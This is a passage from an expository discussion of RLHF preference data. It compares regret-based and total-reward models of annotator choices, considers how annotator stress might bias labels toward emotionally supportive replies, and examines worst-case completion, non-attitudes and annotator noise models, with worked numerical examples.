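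In one example, Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and drives towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash, but the driver escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5.

| Clip | *V* at the start | Reward during the clip | *V* at the end | Shortfall |
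|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A person who judges clips by shortfall will almost certainly prefer the second one. But the usual model adds up only the rewards during each clip, and predicts a 99% preference for the first. If a program turns her answer into a half-space, the resulting constraint requires scraping the wall to be at least as good as not touching it. This excludes the true reward function from the feasible set, even though she made no mistake. An error budget could keep the true reward function in the set, but it would have to count her correct answer as an error.

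Using human preferences collected in a simple grid world, Knox and colleagues found that their shortfall model predicted people's choices better than a model based on total reward, and that the reward functions learned with it led to behaviour that better matched people's interests. They also prove that unlimited preferences based on shortfall determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while preferences based on total reward may not. But the model relies on the demanding assumptions that annotators recognise good decisions, which is hard in an unfamiliar task, and ignore luck, so that they would mark down buying a lottery ticket even if it won.

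The distinction matters little for the four replies in the running example. Each is a complete reply to the same prompt, so the best attainable value is the same for all four. It cancels when we subtract one shortfall from another, leaving the ordinary difference in reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models uses single-step decisions like these. The two preference models can differ when annotators compare parts of a long conversation or of an agent's work.

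Developers can try to make annotators fit the model instead of finding a better model of annotators. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people's choices fitted either model closely after training, or when the screen showed the relevant totals. Real developers can't show those totals because they don't know the true rewards. Training carried over poorly to a new task. For one of the models it had no effect there, possibly because the procedure was tiring. Changing only the question's wording had a significant effect in some cases but not others.

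### The annotator's state

All of these models also treat an annotator's judgement as constant, even when she becomes tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could change what people prefer. In particular, annotators under strain might favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

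They use illustrative numbers to show why averaging might not help. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the supportive reply. A true 50% preference then becomes 53%, however many people answer, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. With a penalty of strength 0.1 for leaving the reference policy, training multiplies the odds of the supportive reply by an extra factor of 3.3.

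Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. If answers have a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200 annotators, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for preference annotators. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim that strain has affected any particular model. They suggest checking whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. Stable preferences would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test is to check whether a preference for unconditional support grows with exposure to disturbing material, but only the companies have the records needed to do this.

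Their planned pilot study can't settle the question. It would measure the emotional style of three versions of one open language model on 200 prompts. GPT-4o, not a person, judged the new comparisons used in that model's preference training, so a change in style would be weak evidence about stressed human annotators.

### Does the worst case put its doubt in the wrong place?

Worst-case completion treats a recorded answer as certain and an unrecorded one as completely unknown unless transitivity settles it. This is an odd way to distribute doubt. Suppose 10% of recorded answers are wrong. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 69.6% of new contractors' answers. If 10% of those answers were also wrong, and the errors were unrelated to the predictions, the models would have predicted about 75% of the contractors' true preferences. Worst-case completion would still treat the recorded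 answers as certain, though only 90% were right, and would ignore the models' predictions for the unrecorded ones.

Inferred preferences are even less reliable than recorded ones. Annotator 2's preference for B over C follows from two of her answers. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, both are right only 81% of the time. The program still stores the inference as a fact.

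The objection is much stronger for the recorded pairs than for the missing ones. A predictor that is right 75% of the time on average can be wrong about a whole class of pairs that nobody compares, as in the earlier example where the observed wins put a poor reply first. Refusing to guess the missing answers guards against such errors. No similar argument justifies trusting recorded answers completely, and the choice in the running example depends on doing so.

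A non-attitude carries no information, so it is natural to delete the answer and treat the pair as unanswered. The table shows the result when the developer knows which one of the five answers is a non-attitude.

| Answer deleted | Max regret of A | Max regret of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | B |
| Annotator 1: A over C | 7 | 5 | B |
| Annotator 1: A over D | 7 | 6 | B |
| Annotator 2: B over A | 6 | 9 | A |
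| Annotator 2: A over C | 7 | 7 | A or B |
| Annotator 3: C over D | 6 | 6 | A or B |

C and D always have a max regret of at least 8. If the developer doesn't know which answer is empty, she has to guard against every row. A then has a max regret of 7 and B has 9, the same as with a budget of one wrong answer, so she chooses A. But if repeated questions show that the empty answer is Annotator 1's preference for A over D, she can keep B with a max regret of 6. The consistency checks therefore help a worst-case method even if they never correct a label, because they show which answer to doubt.

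An easier remedy is to let annotators say they don't know. A partial ranking can leave a pair they are unsure about unranked, whereas a forced choice would record it as a certain preference.

Asking only the most useful questions may make the problem worse. The current solution strategy concentrates on the leading options, and if these are close in quality, annotators will make unusually many errors. Borda scoring counts each step in a ranking as a full point, so confusing two nearly equal replies can change the calculated regret a lot even though it does little real harm.

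### Could a better noise model absorb all this?

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that statisticians already have tools for modeling annotators' errors. A Bradley–Terry model can include a reliability parameter for each annotator and a difficulty parameter for each item, and more elaborate versions could represent whatever pattern the errors follow.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that the four types of answer need different treatment. They say that adding parameters to a single noise model would make it harder to distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative only for a particular wording. They add that the inconsistency they found is skewed towards lower harm ratings, which standard noise models handle badly.

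The second point is weaker for comparisons, because an annotator's leniency cancels out if she is equally lenient towards both replies. The first point is stronger. A model could in principle include a separate category for empty answers, but ordinary preference data can't show which category an answer belongs to.

When annotators split evenly between two replies, the vote doesn't show whether they have firm but opposing preferences or are all guessing. Asking them again a week later can distinguish the two, because nearly all annotators with firm preferences will repeat their answers, while only about half of those guessing will.

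Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They acknowledge that it is still unclear whether filtering or reweighting answers based on these repeats produces a better reward model.
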